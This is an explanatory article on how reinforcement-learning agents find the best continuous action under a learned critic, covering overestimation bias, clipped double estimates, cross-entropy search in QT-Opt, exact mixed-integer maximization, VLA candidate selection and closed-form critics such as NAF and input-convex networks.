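# Strong and amortized maximization of learned Q-functions over continuous actions

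## Why finding the best action is hard, and why critic errors matter

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent observes a state (for a robot arm, say, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an action (the torques on those joints), and receives a numerical reward and the next state. The agent aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the current step on, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

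Many agents learn a Q-function, also called the critic, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. If the critic were perfect, the agent would only need to take the action with the highest critic value in each state. Any procedure that looks for that action is a maximizer. Some maximizers run a new search in every state. Others are amortized, meaning that the designer trains a second network, the actor, over many states to output a good action directly, without a new search.

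A better maximizer may not find better actions, because critics have errors, and a search for the highest critic value is partly a search for the largest positive error.

### The training target

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, trains the critic from single steps of experience. Suppose the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The algorithm computes a training target,

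y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′,

and nudges the critic so that Q(s, a) moves towards y. The return from s is the reward now plus the discounted return from s′, and the critic's own highest value in s′ is the best available guess at the latter. So the critic learns partly from its own outputs, and whatever is wrong with its values in s′ leaks into its value for s.

Finding the best action is easy when there are only a few. DQN, the Atari-playing system studied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), uses a network that outputs one value per action, and the program picks the action with the largest value. Actions in a continuous range can't all be listed, and a grid that approximates the range quickly becomes large. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015)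 gives the example of an arm with seven joints, where only three settings per joint already make 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. Ten settings per joint would make ten million.

Without a grid, every step requires the agent to maximize a function with many peaks. Following the slope uphill from some starting action finds a peak, but not necessarily the highest. *CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) notes that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard even for a plain network of ReLUs, units that pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. In theory, the paper's own exact method takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs, although modern solvers do far better in practice. Designers have responded by searching anyway, building critics whose maximum they can compute directly, training actors, or limiting which actions the maximizer may compare.

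An agent can need a maximizer in three places, and DDPG, the algorithm of Lillicrap and colleagues, uses its actor in all three. The actor supplies a′ in the training target, chooses the actions that collect new data, with random noise added for exploration, and chooses the finished agent's actions, without the noise. A designer can use a different maximizer in each place, and mistakes have different consequences in each. When the finished agent picks an overvalued action, it loses some reward. When the agent picks one while collecting data, it also loses reward, but it observes the action's actual result, and the critic can learn from that. The agent never executes the a′ in a training target, so the critic's value for a′ enters the next round of learning with no immediate check against the action's actual result.

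### Critic value, true value and error

Let T(s, a) be the true value of an action, the return it would really bring on average, and let e(s, a) be the critic error. Then

Q(s, a) = T(s, a) + e(s, a), and so T(s, a) = Q(s, a) − e(s, a).

A maximizer chooses actions using only the critic's value, Q. Suppose a weak maximizer returns an action with critic value 10, and the critic overestimates it by 1, so its true value is 9. A stronger maximizer finds an action with critic value 12, but the critic overestimates it by 4, so its true value is 8 and the agent does worse. In general, a stronger maximizer helps only if the critic value rises by more than the overestimation does.

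The optimization gap measures how well a maximizer does that job. It is the critic's highest value in a state minus its value for the action the maximizer returned. The gap is never negative, and a perfect maximizer has a gap of zero. It is called an amortization gap when it arises because a trained network replaces a fresh search. Both gaps compare values from the same critic, so a small gap is no evidence that the critic is right.

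Gap and error together limit how much true value the agent can lose. If a is the action the maximizer returned and a° the truly best one, then

T(s, a°) − T(s, a) ≤ gap + e(s, a) − e(s, a°).

This follows because the critic's value for a° cannot exceed its maximum over actions, which is Q(s, a) plus the gap. Stronger search shrinks the first term on the right but can also raise the second, and most of the disagreement about maximizers is about how much the second term rises.

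### Why the chosen action tends to look too good

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, first explained why the errors at chosen actions tend to be positive. Suppose each action's error averages zero, so each estimate is unbiased. The maximum still picks the action with the highest sum of true value T and error e, and an action with a positive error is more likely to win. Therefore E[max(T + e)] ≥ max T, which is an instance of Jensen's inequality.

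Their calculation takes n equally good actions with independent errors, uniform between −ε and ε. The largest of n uniform draws sits on average a fraction n/(n+1) of the way up the interval, so the maximum exceeds the true value by

2εn/(n+1) − ε = ε(n−1)/(n+1).

The expected overestimate is a third of ε for two actions, two thirds of ε for five, and nearly ε for very many. The training target then multiplies it by γ.

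Normal errors, unlike uniform ones, have no upper bound, so the bias grows without limit as actions are added, though slowly. For N equally good actions with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the bias is the expected maximum error, which the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives as 1.54σ at N = 10 and 2.51σ at N = 100. *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann, 2022) gives 3.24σ at N = 1,000, roughly double the bias at N = 10.

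The expected largest error among N actions is also at most σ√(2 ln N), and the proof in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) does not require the errors to be independent. *QSIM* (2026) applies this bound to teams of agents. The number of combined actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the bound grows with the square root of the number of agents. The same is true of the number of joints in a robot arm. For the grid of 2,187 actions, the bound is 3.9σ.

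This bias is largest when the actions are equally good. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, a name introduced by Smith and Winkler (2006) in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their example has three options whose estimates have normal errors with standard deviation σ, and it measures expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put this at 0.85σ when the options are equally good, 0.54σ when their true values are one σ apart and 0.21σ when they are two σ apart. The original paper gave 0.22σ for a separation of one σ because of a simulation error. Thrun and Schwartz expected large biases in fine-grained navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and small ones in games with few good moves.

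Overestimating the value of the chosen action does not necessarily make the choice worse. If all actions are equally good, choosing the one with the most favorable error loses nothing at that step, and the inflated value does harm only if it enters a training target. Suppose instead that true values also vary across actions, normally and independently of the errors, with standard deviation τ. Then, on average, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of any gain in critic value is real, so taking the best of more candidates increases the overestimation but still finds better actions on average. Stronger search can make the agent's choices worse on average only if the errors are less well behaved than this.

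### How real critic errors differ

Real errors are less well behaved, in two ways that pull in opposite directions.

One network computes the values of all actions, and it usually gives similar errors to similar actions, so the errors for a thousand nearly identical torques are far from independent. Suppose every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a shared part and a private part. The shared part moves all the values up or down together without affecting which action ranks highest, so only the private parts contribute to the bias, and the expected maximum shrinks by a factor √(1 − ρ). With 100 actions and ρ = 0.9, the bias is 0.79σ, compared with 2.51σ for independent errors. Because similar actions have similar errors, a continuous range doesn't imply an infinite bias, even though it contains infinitely many actions. In a real critic the correlation varies with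 the distance between actions, and this simple formula doesn't apply. Thrun and Schwartz conceded that dependent errors "prove difficult to quantify and analyze", and that still seems fair.

Real errors, however, need not be the same size everywhere. A critic has little evidence about actions unlike any in its data, and a maximizer that searches the whole range can reach them. Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated a related problem in a small example where the estimates were fitted across states rather than actions. They gave ten actions identical true values in every state and fitted a polynomial to each action's exact, noise-free values at a handful of states. The highest of the ten curves still lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample exactly but did worse between the samples.

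They also proved a bound that doesn't assume the errors are independent. If m actions are equally good, and the errors in a state sum to zero with mean square C, then the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). Requiring the errors to sum to zero is a strong condition, but the bound holds whatever their source.

Overestimation can occur even without an exact maximum. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that an actor's step up the critic's slope causes overestimation if the step is small enough and the critic is not too low on average at the actions that a step up the true value's slope would have reached. They then trained DDPG on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, and found that the critic's values were clearly higher than the returns the agent obtained.

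### How the target compounds the bias

One inflated maximum would be a modest problem. Q-learning, however, feeds each maximum into the target for the preceding state, whose inflated value enters the target for the state before that. Suppose that every maximization adds the same bias b, and let B be the excess in the critic's values once learning has settled. Each target contains γ times an excess of B + b, so

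B = γ(B + b), which gives B = γb/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the excess is 9b, and at γ = 0.99 it is 99b. With ten equally good actions and independent normal errors of standard deviation σ in every state, b is 1.54σ, so at γ = 0.99 the critic is about 152σ too high. The excess grows with the number of backups. At γ = 0.99, a chain of 10 backups gives about 9b and a chain of 100 gives about 63b. These figures are close to a worst case, since real tasks contain states where one action is clearly best and b is small.

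Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that overestimation would do no harm if it were the same everywhere, because the ranking of actions would not change. In practice it differs between states and actions. Thrun and Schwartz analysed tasks where the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal. Discounting makes the correct values rise with each step toward the goal, and overestimation flattens that rise. If every maximization adds c, states far from the goal come to look as good as near ones once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is about 0.95 for c = 0.05. Their analysis requires a very accurate critic. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, ε has to stay below 0.0094, under 1% of the goal reward, even with every later value on the path already correct.

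In their simulated robot task, which had five actions and rewards of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for collisions, even the best-performing approximator failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of the less successful networks often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no return could exceed 1. DQN showed the same pattern on a larger scale two decades later. In the two Atari games where van Hasselt and colleagues saw the most extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began.

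Recent theory supports the idea that positive and negative errors behave differently. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) splits the error of Q-learning into positive and negative parts and derives a separate convergence rate for each. The maximum can amplify positive errors, while negative errors obey a sharper bound. Both rates are upper bounds, so a particular run need not show the difference.

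Taking the maximum in the target can speed up learning, so these problems alone are not reason enough to drop it. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, a 2025 paper on online reinforcement learning, compares a target that takes the maximum over actions with one that averages over the current policy's actions, with noise added to the values in both. The learner that used the maximum converged faster, but to values above the optimal ones.

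### Two critics in place of one

The bias arises because the same value estimates both select the action and evaluate it. Van Hasselt's earlier method, Double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses one to select the action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, the second critic is no more likely to overestimate an action because the first did. Double DQN reduces the computation by using an older copy of the same network as the second critic. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) returns to training two Q-functions and reports less overestimation and better aggregate scores than Double DQN across 57 Atari games.

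With an actor, Fujimoto and colleagues found that the older copy was too similar to the current critic to help much, and that even two trained critics left some overestimation because both learn from the same data. Their algorithm, TD3, addresses this with a clipped double estimate. Both critics train towards y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)), where a′ comes from an actor trained to maximize Q₁ alone. If Q₂ is lower, that suggests Q₁ is too high at a′, and the target uses Q₂; otherwise the target is the ordinary one. Taking the minimum biases the estimate downwards. For an action fixed in advance, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ in both critics, the smaller value is on average 0.56σ below the truth. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because an actor avoids undervalued actions, so low values spread less readily than high ones. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues,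 in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, object that the control is coarse, since the number of critics must be a whole number, and that adding critics deepens the underestimation. Several later methods, listed in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025), aim to correct TD3's underestimation. A stronger maximizer may therefore do less damage under a clipped target than under a plain one, and may even offset some of the downward bias.

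## The case for searching the critic at every decision

The most direct way to maximize a critic is to run a new search in every state. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) made the best-known case for this, using robot arms that learned to pick objects out of a bin. In that task, movements towards an object should have high values and movements into the gap between two objects should have low ones, so the critic needs several peaks. This ruled out critics restricted to a single peak, whose maximum can be computed with a formula. *QT-Opt* also rejected trained actors, because such methods were "notoriously unstable" and repeating the training with different settings until something worked was impractical at the project's scale.

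A plausible cause of the instability is that the actor and critic train on each other's mistakes. The critic's training targets depend on the actor's actions, and the actor learns from the critic's slopes. Quillen, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, blame this mutual dependence for their trouble with actors. A search has nothing to train, so it can't fall behind the critic. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EXPO*, count this as a separate advantage, because a change in the critic immediately changes the agent's behavior and the next training targets, whereas an actor needs many small updates to catch up. Ryu and colleagues add that a search easily handles limits on the allowed actions, such as safety limits, which may be hard to build into an actor.

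Only the argument about several peaks concerns how well a search maximizes the critic. The other arguments would hold even if a search maximized it no better than an actor does, and most of the evidence concerns them.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a search that uses only the critic's values and ignores its slopes. The designer sets the number of rounds, the number of actions to sample in each round and the number to keep, which *Q-Learning for Continuous Actions with Cross-Entropy Guided Policies* (2019) calls the winners. Each round has four steps:

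1. Draw the samples from a probability distribution over actions, usually a Gaussian.
2. Compute the critic's value for each sample.
3. Keep the samples with the highest values.
4. Fit a new Gaussian to the kept samples, using their mean and spread, and draw the next round from it.

Suppose a gripper can move sideways by anything from −10 to 10 centimeters, with one object at −4 and an easier one at 5. Let the critic be

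Q(a) = 0.6 exp(−(a + 4)²/4) + 0.9 exp(−(a − 5)²/4),

which has a peak of 0.60 at −4 and a higher peak of 0.90 at 5. The search draws eight actions per round and keeps three. Two rounds might go like this:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, action | −7 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Critic value | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Round 2, action | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
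| Critic value | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The highest-scoring actions in round 1 are 3, 4 and 6. Their mean is 4.3 and their standard deviation is 1.2, so round 2 samples mostly around the easier object. The best action in round 2 is 5.2, with a critic value of 0.89. The optimization gap is 0.01 after only 16 critic evaluations.

The outcome depends on the first random draw. If round 1 had contained −4 instead of −2, the winners would have been −4, 4 and 6. Their mean is 2, in the gap between the objects, where the critic value is below 0.10. The standard deviation would have been 4.3, wide enough for some of the next samples to land near a peak, but a search with only two rounds could easily have stopped well short of the maximum. Kalashnikov and colleagues describe CEM as "moderately robust" to local peaks in low-dimensional problems. That seems about right,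 since a fixed number of samples covers the range more thinly as dimensions are added.

### How QT-Opt works

QT-Opt draws 64 actions per round, keeps the best 6 and runs two rounds, so every decision takes 128 evaluations of the critic. The critic is a convolutional network with 1.2 million parameters. Its first layers process only the camera image, and the action enters at a later layer, so a program can run the first layers once and reuse their output for all 128 candidates.

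The state consists of the image, the gripper's height and whether the gripper is open. An action has eight numbers: three for the gripper's movement, two that encode a single angle of rotation, one each for opening and closing the gripper, and one for ending the attempt. Only four continuous quantities need to be searched, three distances and an angle, which suits CEM. An attempt lasts at most 20 steps. The reward is 1 if the gripper holds an object above a certain height at the end, and each earlier step carries a penalty of 0.05.

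The same search chooses the finished agent's actions and the a′ in the training targets. It also chose most of the actions later in data collection, when the robots took a random action 20% of the time. The earlier data came from a hand-written program that succeeded on 15–30% of its attempts, because a robot moving at random would almost never have earned a reward.

Two lagged copies of the critic supply the values for the targets. The first, Q₁, uses a slow moving average of the critic's parameters. The second, Q₂, is Q₁ as it stood about 6,000 training steps earlier. CEM searches Q₁ for its best action a′ in the next state, and the target is

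y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

This is a clipped double estimate in which an older copy takes the place of a separately trained critic. Fujimoto and colleagues had found that an older copy helped little, but here taking the smaller value made a large difference. On real robots, with stored data only, the success rate was 63% when one copy chose the action and another evaluated it, and 81% with the minimum. The difference was slight in simulation, where the robots kept collecting data with the current policy, and Kalashnikov and colleagues infer that the minimum matters most when learning from stored data. This makes sense if overestimation is the problem, because a robot learning only from stored data can't try the actions that the current critic overvalues and record what happens.

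QT-Opt has other protections against inflated values. Its discount factor of 0.9 limits how far a bias can compound, and the critic's last layer keeps every value between 0 and 1. Its success is therefore evidence that strong search works when combined with several protections, but little evidence that it would work without them.

Training required considerable computation because every stored transition it used needed a CEM search to compute its target. The project spread this work over up to 1,000 machines with about 14,000 processor cores.

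### What QT-Opt achieved

Seven robots collected 580,000 grasp attempts over four months. Using a critic trained only on this stored data, robots picked up unfamiliar objects in 87% of attempts. The robots then collected 28,000 more grasps with the current policy while training continued. Success rose to 96%, although the new grasps made up less than 5% of the data.

Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new data worked as a kind of "hard negative mining", letting the policy "quickly correct erroneous and over-optimistic extrapolations". On this account, the robot tries actions that the critic overvalues, and the critic learns from the failures. If so, collecting data with a strong maximizer helps correct the critic errors that the maximizer exploits. But the researchers offer this only as a likely explanation, and the extra training and the greater relevance of fresh data could also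 account for some of the gain.

In a simulated experiment, Kalashnikov and colleagues found evidence that a searched critic needs data on a wide variety of actions. They compared data from a scripted policy with data from a poor learned policy, each of which succeeded about 30% of the time. Training on 300,000 transitions from the scripted policy gave 20% success, and the same number from the learned policy gave 37%. An equal mixture, still 300,000 in total, gave 86%. The scripted policy nearly always moved down early in an attempt and up later, so its data contained little about the alternatives, which CEM also uses the critic to score.

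QT-Opt's main comparison is with an earlier grasping system by Levine and colleagues, which succeeded in 78% of attempts. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Irpan and Pastor, 2018) reports that QT-Opt reduced failures by more than a factor of five. When Kalashnikov and colleagues retrained the earlier system on 400,000 grasps from their own data, it reached 67%. These large differences aren't evidence against actors, because the earlier system had no actor either. It predicted whether a movement would lead to a successful grasp and searched for the movement with the best prediction. QT-Opt differs from it mainly in learning the long-term value of actions, such as pushing blocks apart before grasping one, and in controlling when the gripper opens and closes. Kalashnikov and colleagues report no actor trained on the same 580,000 grasps as QT-Opt.

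### A direct comparison with an actor

Quillen and colleagues made that comparison in simulation. A robot arm had 15 steps to position its gripper over a bin, and each action had four dimensions, three for movement and one for rotation. In one task the arm could pick up any object, and the test used 100 objects absent from training. In the other it had to find a particular kind of object in clutter. The learners started with 10,000, 100,000 or a million random grasps.

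One of the methods was a double Q-learning agent without an actor, and another was DDPG, which Quillen and colleagues treat as Q-learning with an approximate maximizer. The two train their critics almost identically, except that DDPG's actor supplies a′. Q-learning did well on both tasks, especially with little data, while DDPG was typically the worst of all the methods. Quillen and colleagues also varied the learning rate, network size, discount factor and exploration schedule, with nine random seeds. DDPG's success dropped steeply under all but the best settings, while Q-learning's was fairly stable. They acknowledge that an actor produces an action much faster than a search does and that training one can speed up learning, but they conclude that the loss of stability is too great.

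This is the best early evidence for searching, but it is weaker evidence for strong maximization than it may appear. The Q-learning agent used CEM, with three rounds of 64 samples, only to choose the actions it executed. For training targets, it drew 16 actions uniformly at random and took the one with the highest critic value. In four dimensions, 16 points only make a grid with two settings per dimension. On average, the best of 16 random actions has a higher critic value than about 94% of the action range, but that value can still be far below the critic's maximum if the peak is narrow. So a crude maximizer in the targets was enough to beat the actor. Some other learners used no maximizer in their targets. They trained the critic on the returns the robot actually obtained, searched it with CEM when acting, and did about as well as Q-learning or slightly better when data were plentiful.

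It is also unclear whether the actor caused DDPG's problems. Path consistency learning, another method in the study, also trains an actor and also performed poorly, but Quillen and colleagues list it among the methods that were relatively stable across settings. Having an actor therefore can't by itself explain DDPG's sensitivity. Their DDPG also lacked the clipped double estimate, which Fujimoto and colleagues published the same year. The experiment shows that sampling beat the actor-critic methods of the time on a low-dimensional task, but a present-day actor might do better.

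### Climbing the slope, or finding the exact maximum

CEM ignores the critic's slope, although a neural network makes it cheap to compute. Gradient ascent uses it. The search starts from a seed action a₀ and repeats

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + η ∇Q(s, aₜ),

where ∇Q is the direction in which the critic's value rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. It stops when the value hardly changes or after a fixed number of steps. Ryu and colleagues offer this as one of three interchangeable maximizers in their CAQL algorithm, along with CEM and an exact method.

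The result of gradient ascent can depend on the seed. In the gripper example, small steps from a seed at 0 lead left to the peak at −4, which leaves a gap of 0.30, while a seed at 1 leads right to the best action. Trying several seeds and keeping the best result reduces this risk, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of seeds. Gradient ascent handles several peaks less well than CEM in cases like this, but it can make fine adjustments in many dimensions at once.

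The exact method applies to critics made of ReLUs. Ryu and colleagues rewrite the maximization as a mixed-integer program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Consider one unit with inputs x, weights w and bias b. Its output is z = max(0, w·x + b). Let M⁺ and M⁻ be upper and lower bounds on w·x + b over the allowed inputs, and suppose that M⁺ is positive and M⁻ negative. The program gives the unit a binary variable ζ, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and four constraints:

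- z ≥ w·x + b
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ w·x + b − M⁻(1 − ζ)
- z ≤ M⁺ζ

If ζ = 1, the first and third constraints force z to equal w·x + b. If ζ = 0, the second and fourth force z to be 0. The constraints also exclude the wrong choice of ζ. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 2a − 1) for an action a between −1 and 1 has M⁺ = 1 and M⁻ = −3. At a = 0.8, its output should be 0.6. Setting ζ = 0 would require z to be at most 0 and at least 0.6, which is impossible, so ζ must be 1 and z must be 0.6.

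The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer is linear, so its output can serve as the objective. The state is fixed, so the solver chooses only the action, and the constraints determine everything else. A unit that stays on or stays off over the whole range of actions needs no binary variable.

With n binary variables there are 2ⁿ patterns of units being on or off, and the best action for each pattern can be found with an ordinary linear program. The number of patterns is why the worst case is exponential. Most of Ryu and colleagues' experiments used a critic with only 48 hidden units, which still allows about 280 trillion patterns. Modern solvers avoid checking nearly all of these by letting some of the ζs take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the critic value for a whole group of patterns. If that limit is below the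 value of an action already found, the solver can discard the group.

This effort gives the designer a proof that no allowed action has a higher critic value than the chosen one, so the optimization gap is zero. Neither CEM nor gradient ascent can provide that proof. However, an exact maximizer is also certain to find the critic's most inflated action if that action has the highest value, and in experiments by Ryu and colleagues it did best mainly on the smaller tasks. They propose ways to search less, such as letting the solver return approximate solutions while the critic is still inaccurate, or solving the problem for one state and extrapolating to similar states. They also train an optional actor on the results, for use when the agent must act quickly.

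### Later robot systems

Google's later systems kept CEM and changed other parts of the method. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) replaced the single estimate of the return with a distribution, and *MT-Opt* (2021) extended the method to many tasks at once. *PI-QT-Opt* (2022) added a second training objective intended to improve the critic's internal representation. In tests on a real robot, the success rate rose from 17% to 25% at moving objects and from 39% to 52% at knocking them over. PI-QT-Opt ran on the same underlying system, with 3,000 jobs computing targets, so better maximization probably doesn't explain the gain.

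The largest deployment was a fleet of 23 robots that sorted waste in three office buildings. Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep RL at Scale*, used the same CEM procedure to compute targets and to choose actions, with ten-dimensional actions and one decision per second. Their best design correctly sorted 84% of misplaced objects in difficult test scenes. They warn that CEM works only if the actions the robots execute resemble the ones CEM samples when computing targets. Otherwise, CEM evaluates the critic on actions that the data don't cover, as in the simulated experiment with scripted data.

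Many robot policies now start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Designers first train it to imitate demonstrations. Many of these models generate an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, so different noise gives different candidate actions. This allows a simpler kind of search called best-of-N, which draws N candidates from the model and takes the one the critic scores highest.

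Dong and colleagues built EXPO around this idea, for a reason similar to the one behind QT-Opt. EXPO uses a large model that generates actions through a series of refinement steps. Training this model to maximize the critic directly would require passing the critic's gradient back through every step, which tends to be unstable. EXPO therefore trains the large model only to imitate, and trains a small actor to make limited adjustments to the candidate actions. It then picks the original or adjusted action with the highest critic value, both for acting and for computing training targets. EXPO still uses an actor for local improvements, but the final choice comes from the search.

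*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung et al., 2026) applied the method to real robot arms. A VLA proposes eight short sequences of movements, the small actor adjusts each one, and the robot executes whichever of the 16 original and adjusted sequences has the highest Q-value. The targets use the smaller of the values from two critics chosen at random from ten. After an average of 19 minutes of robot data per task, with some human corrections during training, the robots succeeded in all 30 test attempts on each of eight tasks, which included flipping a toy egg and plugging in a string of lights. Imitation alone averaged 20.5 successes out of 30. A method that trains a network to choose the VLA's noise averaged 19 on the four tasks where it was tested, but it couldn't use the human corrections or retrain the VLA, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

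Drawing candidates from a large model is slow, and an object may have moved by the time they are ready. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung et al., 2026) deals with this by generating candidates while the robot is still executing its previous movements. When the next movement is due, the small actor adjusts the candidates to the latest camera image and the critic picks one. To compute training targets, an additional small critic can score the random noise directly, so the VLA only has to turn the most promising noise into an action. On four tasks with moving objects, average success rose from 42% to 97% with at most ten minutes of robot data per task.

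Other systems search only when acting. *RoboMonkey* (2025) samples actions from a VLA, fits a Gaussian to their movements and rotations, draws new candidates from it and executes the one that a learned reward model scores highest. This resembles one refitting step of CEM, except that *RoboMonkey* fits the Gaussian to all the samples, not just the best. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares only two candidates from the VLA and executes the one with the higher predicted chance of success.

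These systems still search, but over a much narrower set of actions. QT-Opt samples the action range without a model of good behavior to guide it, whereas the VLA systems compare a handful of candidates that are already plausible under the model. The robot will never try an action outside that handful, even if its critic value is much higher. This restriction rules out a better action if the critic's value is accurate, but prevents a mistake if the value is wrong.

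Some designers of industrial control systems favor a full search. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on starting up chemical and other processes, describes replacing the actor with a numerical solver that maximizes the critic at run time. One of its arguments is that an actor trained on stored data can learn to exploit regions where the critic's values are wrongly high. But a solver maximizes the same critic, so it can reach those regions too unless it is kept close to the data.

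## The case for a critic whose maximum can be read off

A designer can avoid search by building the critic from a formula whose maximizing action is one of the network's outputs. Such a closed-form critic has zero optimization gap in every state, and there is no separate actor that could become outdated as the critic changes.

But the formula limits which value functions the critic can represent. If the true values don't fit the formula, the agent finds the exact maximum of a wrong function.

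### A critic shaped like a parabola

The simplest design comes from Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration*, who called it normalized advantage functions, or NAF. For each state, a network outputs a number V(s), an action μ(s) and a lower-triangular matrix L(s). The critic is

Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½ (a − μ(s))ᵀ P(s) (a − μ(s)), with P(s) = L(s)L(s)ᵀ.

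The diagonal entries of L are exponentials, so they are always positive. This makes P positive definite, meaning xᵀPx is positive for every nonzero vector x. The subtracted term is therefore zero at a = μ(s) and positive everywhere else, so μ(s) is the maximizing action and V(s) is its critic value. The training target is then y = r + γV(s′).

With a one-dimensional action, this critic is an upside-down parabola with its top at μ and a steepness set by P. With several dimensions, P can also represent that two joints should move together. For a seven-joint arm, the network needs 36 outputs: 1 for V, 7 for μ and 28 for L. Gu and colleagues also used P to shape the exploration noise, so that the agent varied its actions most in directions where the critic was flat. This improved the policy on one task, hitting a puck towards a target, and made no significant difference on the others.

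Gu and colleagues compared NAF with DDPG on ten simulated tasks. Both used networks of the same size and made the same number of updates per step, and the comparison used each method's best result over several settings. NAF reached the higher score on six tasks, and on eight it needed fewer episodes to come within 5% of its own best score. It did particularly well at tasks that require precision. NAF learned to insert a peg into a hole in 130 episodes, while DDPG took 690 and ended with a worse score. In a reaching task, DDPG's arm kept wobbling around the target, while NAF's slowed and stopped there. But DDPG learned a better gait for a two-legged walker, scoring 2.96 against NAF's 1.85. Gu and colleagues suspect that once the parabola has converged on one good way of moving, the agent has trouble discovering another.

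These results favor NAF over DDPG, a contemporary actor-critic method, but they don't isolate the effect of exact maximization. NAF also trains one network, whereas DDPG trains two on different objectives, and that difference alone could have made learning faster.

### Any shape with a single peak

A parabola falls off equally fast on both sides of its peak, and true values often don't. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, kept the single peak but allowed any concave shape around it. Their network computes −Q and must be convex in the action. Each layer has the form

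zᵢ₊₁ = g(Wzᵢ + Ua + b),

where zᵢ is the output of the layer before and a is the action, which feeds into every layer directly. The network is convex in a if all the weights in W are nonnegative and g is convex and never decreasing, as a ReLU is. Adding convex functions with nonnegative weights gives a convex function, and applying g keeps it convex, so the property passes from layer to layer. The weights in U can have either sign. The state enters through a separate path without these restrictions, so the critic can depend on it in any way.

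The agent has to search for this critic's maximum rather than read it off, but an uphill search can't get stuck on a lower peak. In principle, the search is an ordinary linear program, without the binary variables that Ryu and colleagues need for a general ReLU critic. Amos and colleagues found this impractical and used an approximate method, typically with five iterations. Each iteration adds a plane that touches Q at the current action. Because Q is concave, it lies below all such planes, so together they form an upper bound on Q, and the method moves to an action where this bound is high. An extra term keeps actions away from the edges of the range, which shifts the answer slightly. The method leaves a small gap to the true maximum and takes a modest amount of computation.

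The input-convex critic's freer shape brought no consistent gain over NAF. Across ten simulated tasks, it beat NAF on four, lost on five and tied on one. It scored 3,823 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, compared with 2,910 for DDPG and 2,575 for NAF. But on Walker2d it scored only 298, compared with 1,604 for DDPG and 1,007 for NAF.

### When two different actions are good

Kalashnikov and colleagues rejected single-peaked critics because a bin with several objects requires several peaks. *Actor-Expert* (Lim, Joseph and colleagues, 2018) tests this on a minimal task with a single state and a one-dimensional action between −2 and 2. The reward peaks at 1.0 for action −1 and at 1.5 for action 1, and it is 0 for action 0.

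Each learner ran 20 times. When NAF explored widely, it received high rewards on both sides, fitted one broad parabola over both peaks and put its maximum near 0. For example, suppose the agent tries −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 once each and receives 0, 1, 0, 1.5 and 0. The parabola with the smallest squared error peaks at 0.14, where its value is 0.86. The optimization gap is zero, but the agent chooses an action that earns almost nothing.

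With less exploration, NAF more often settled on one of the two peaks, though sometimes on the lower one. The input-convex learner ended up near the lower peak in about half of its runs. Even when it found the higher peak, its critic was so sharp that the approximate maximizer kept jumping from side to side.

Lim and colleagues then tested whether the critic's form caused the failures. Their own method, which trains an actor with a variant of CEM, almost always found the best action when the critic was an unrestricted network. With an input-convex critic, it did almost as badly as the original input-convex learner. Changing the method's exploration noise hurt performance much less, and most runs still found the best action. This is good evidence that the restriction caused the failures, at least in a task designed to expose it.

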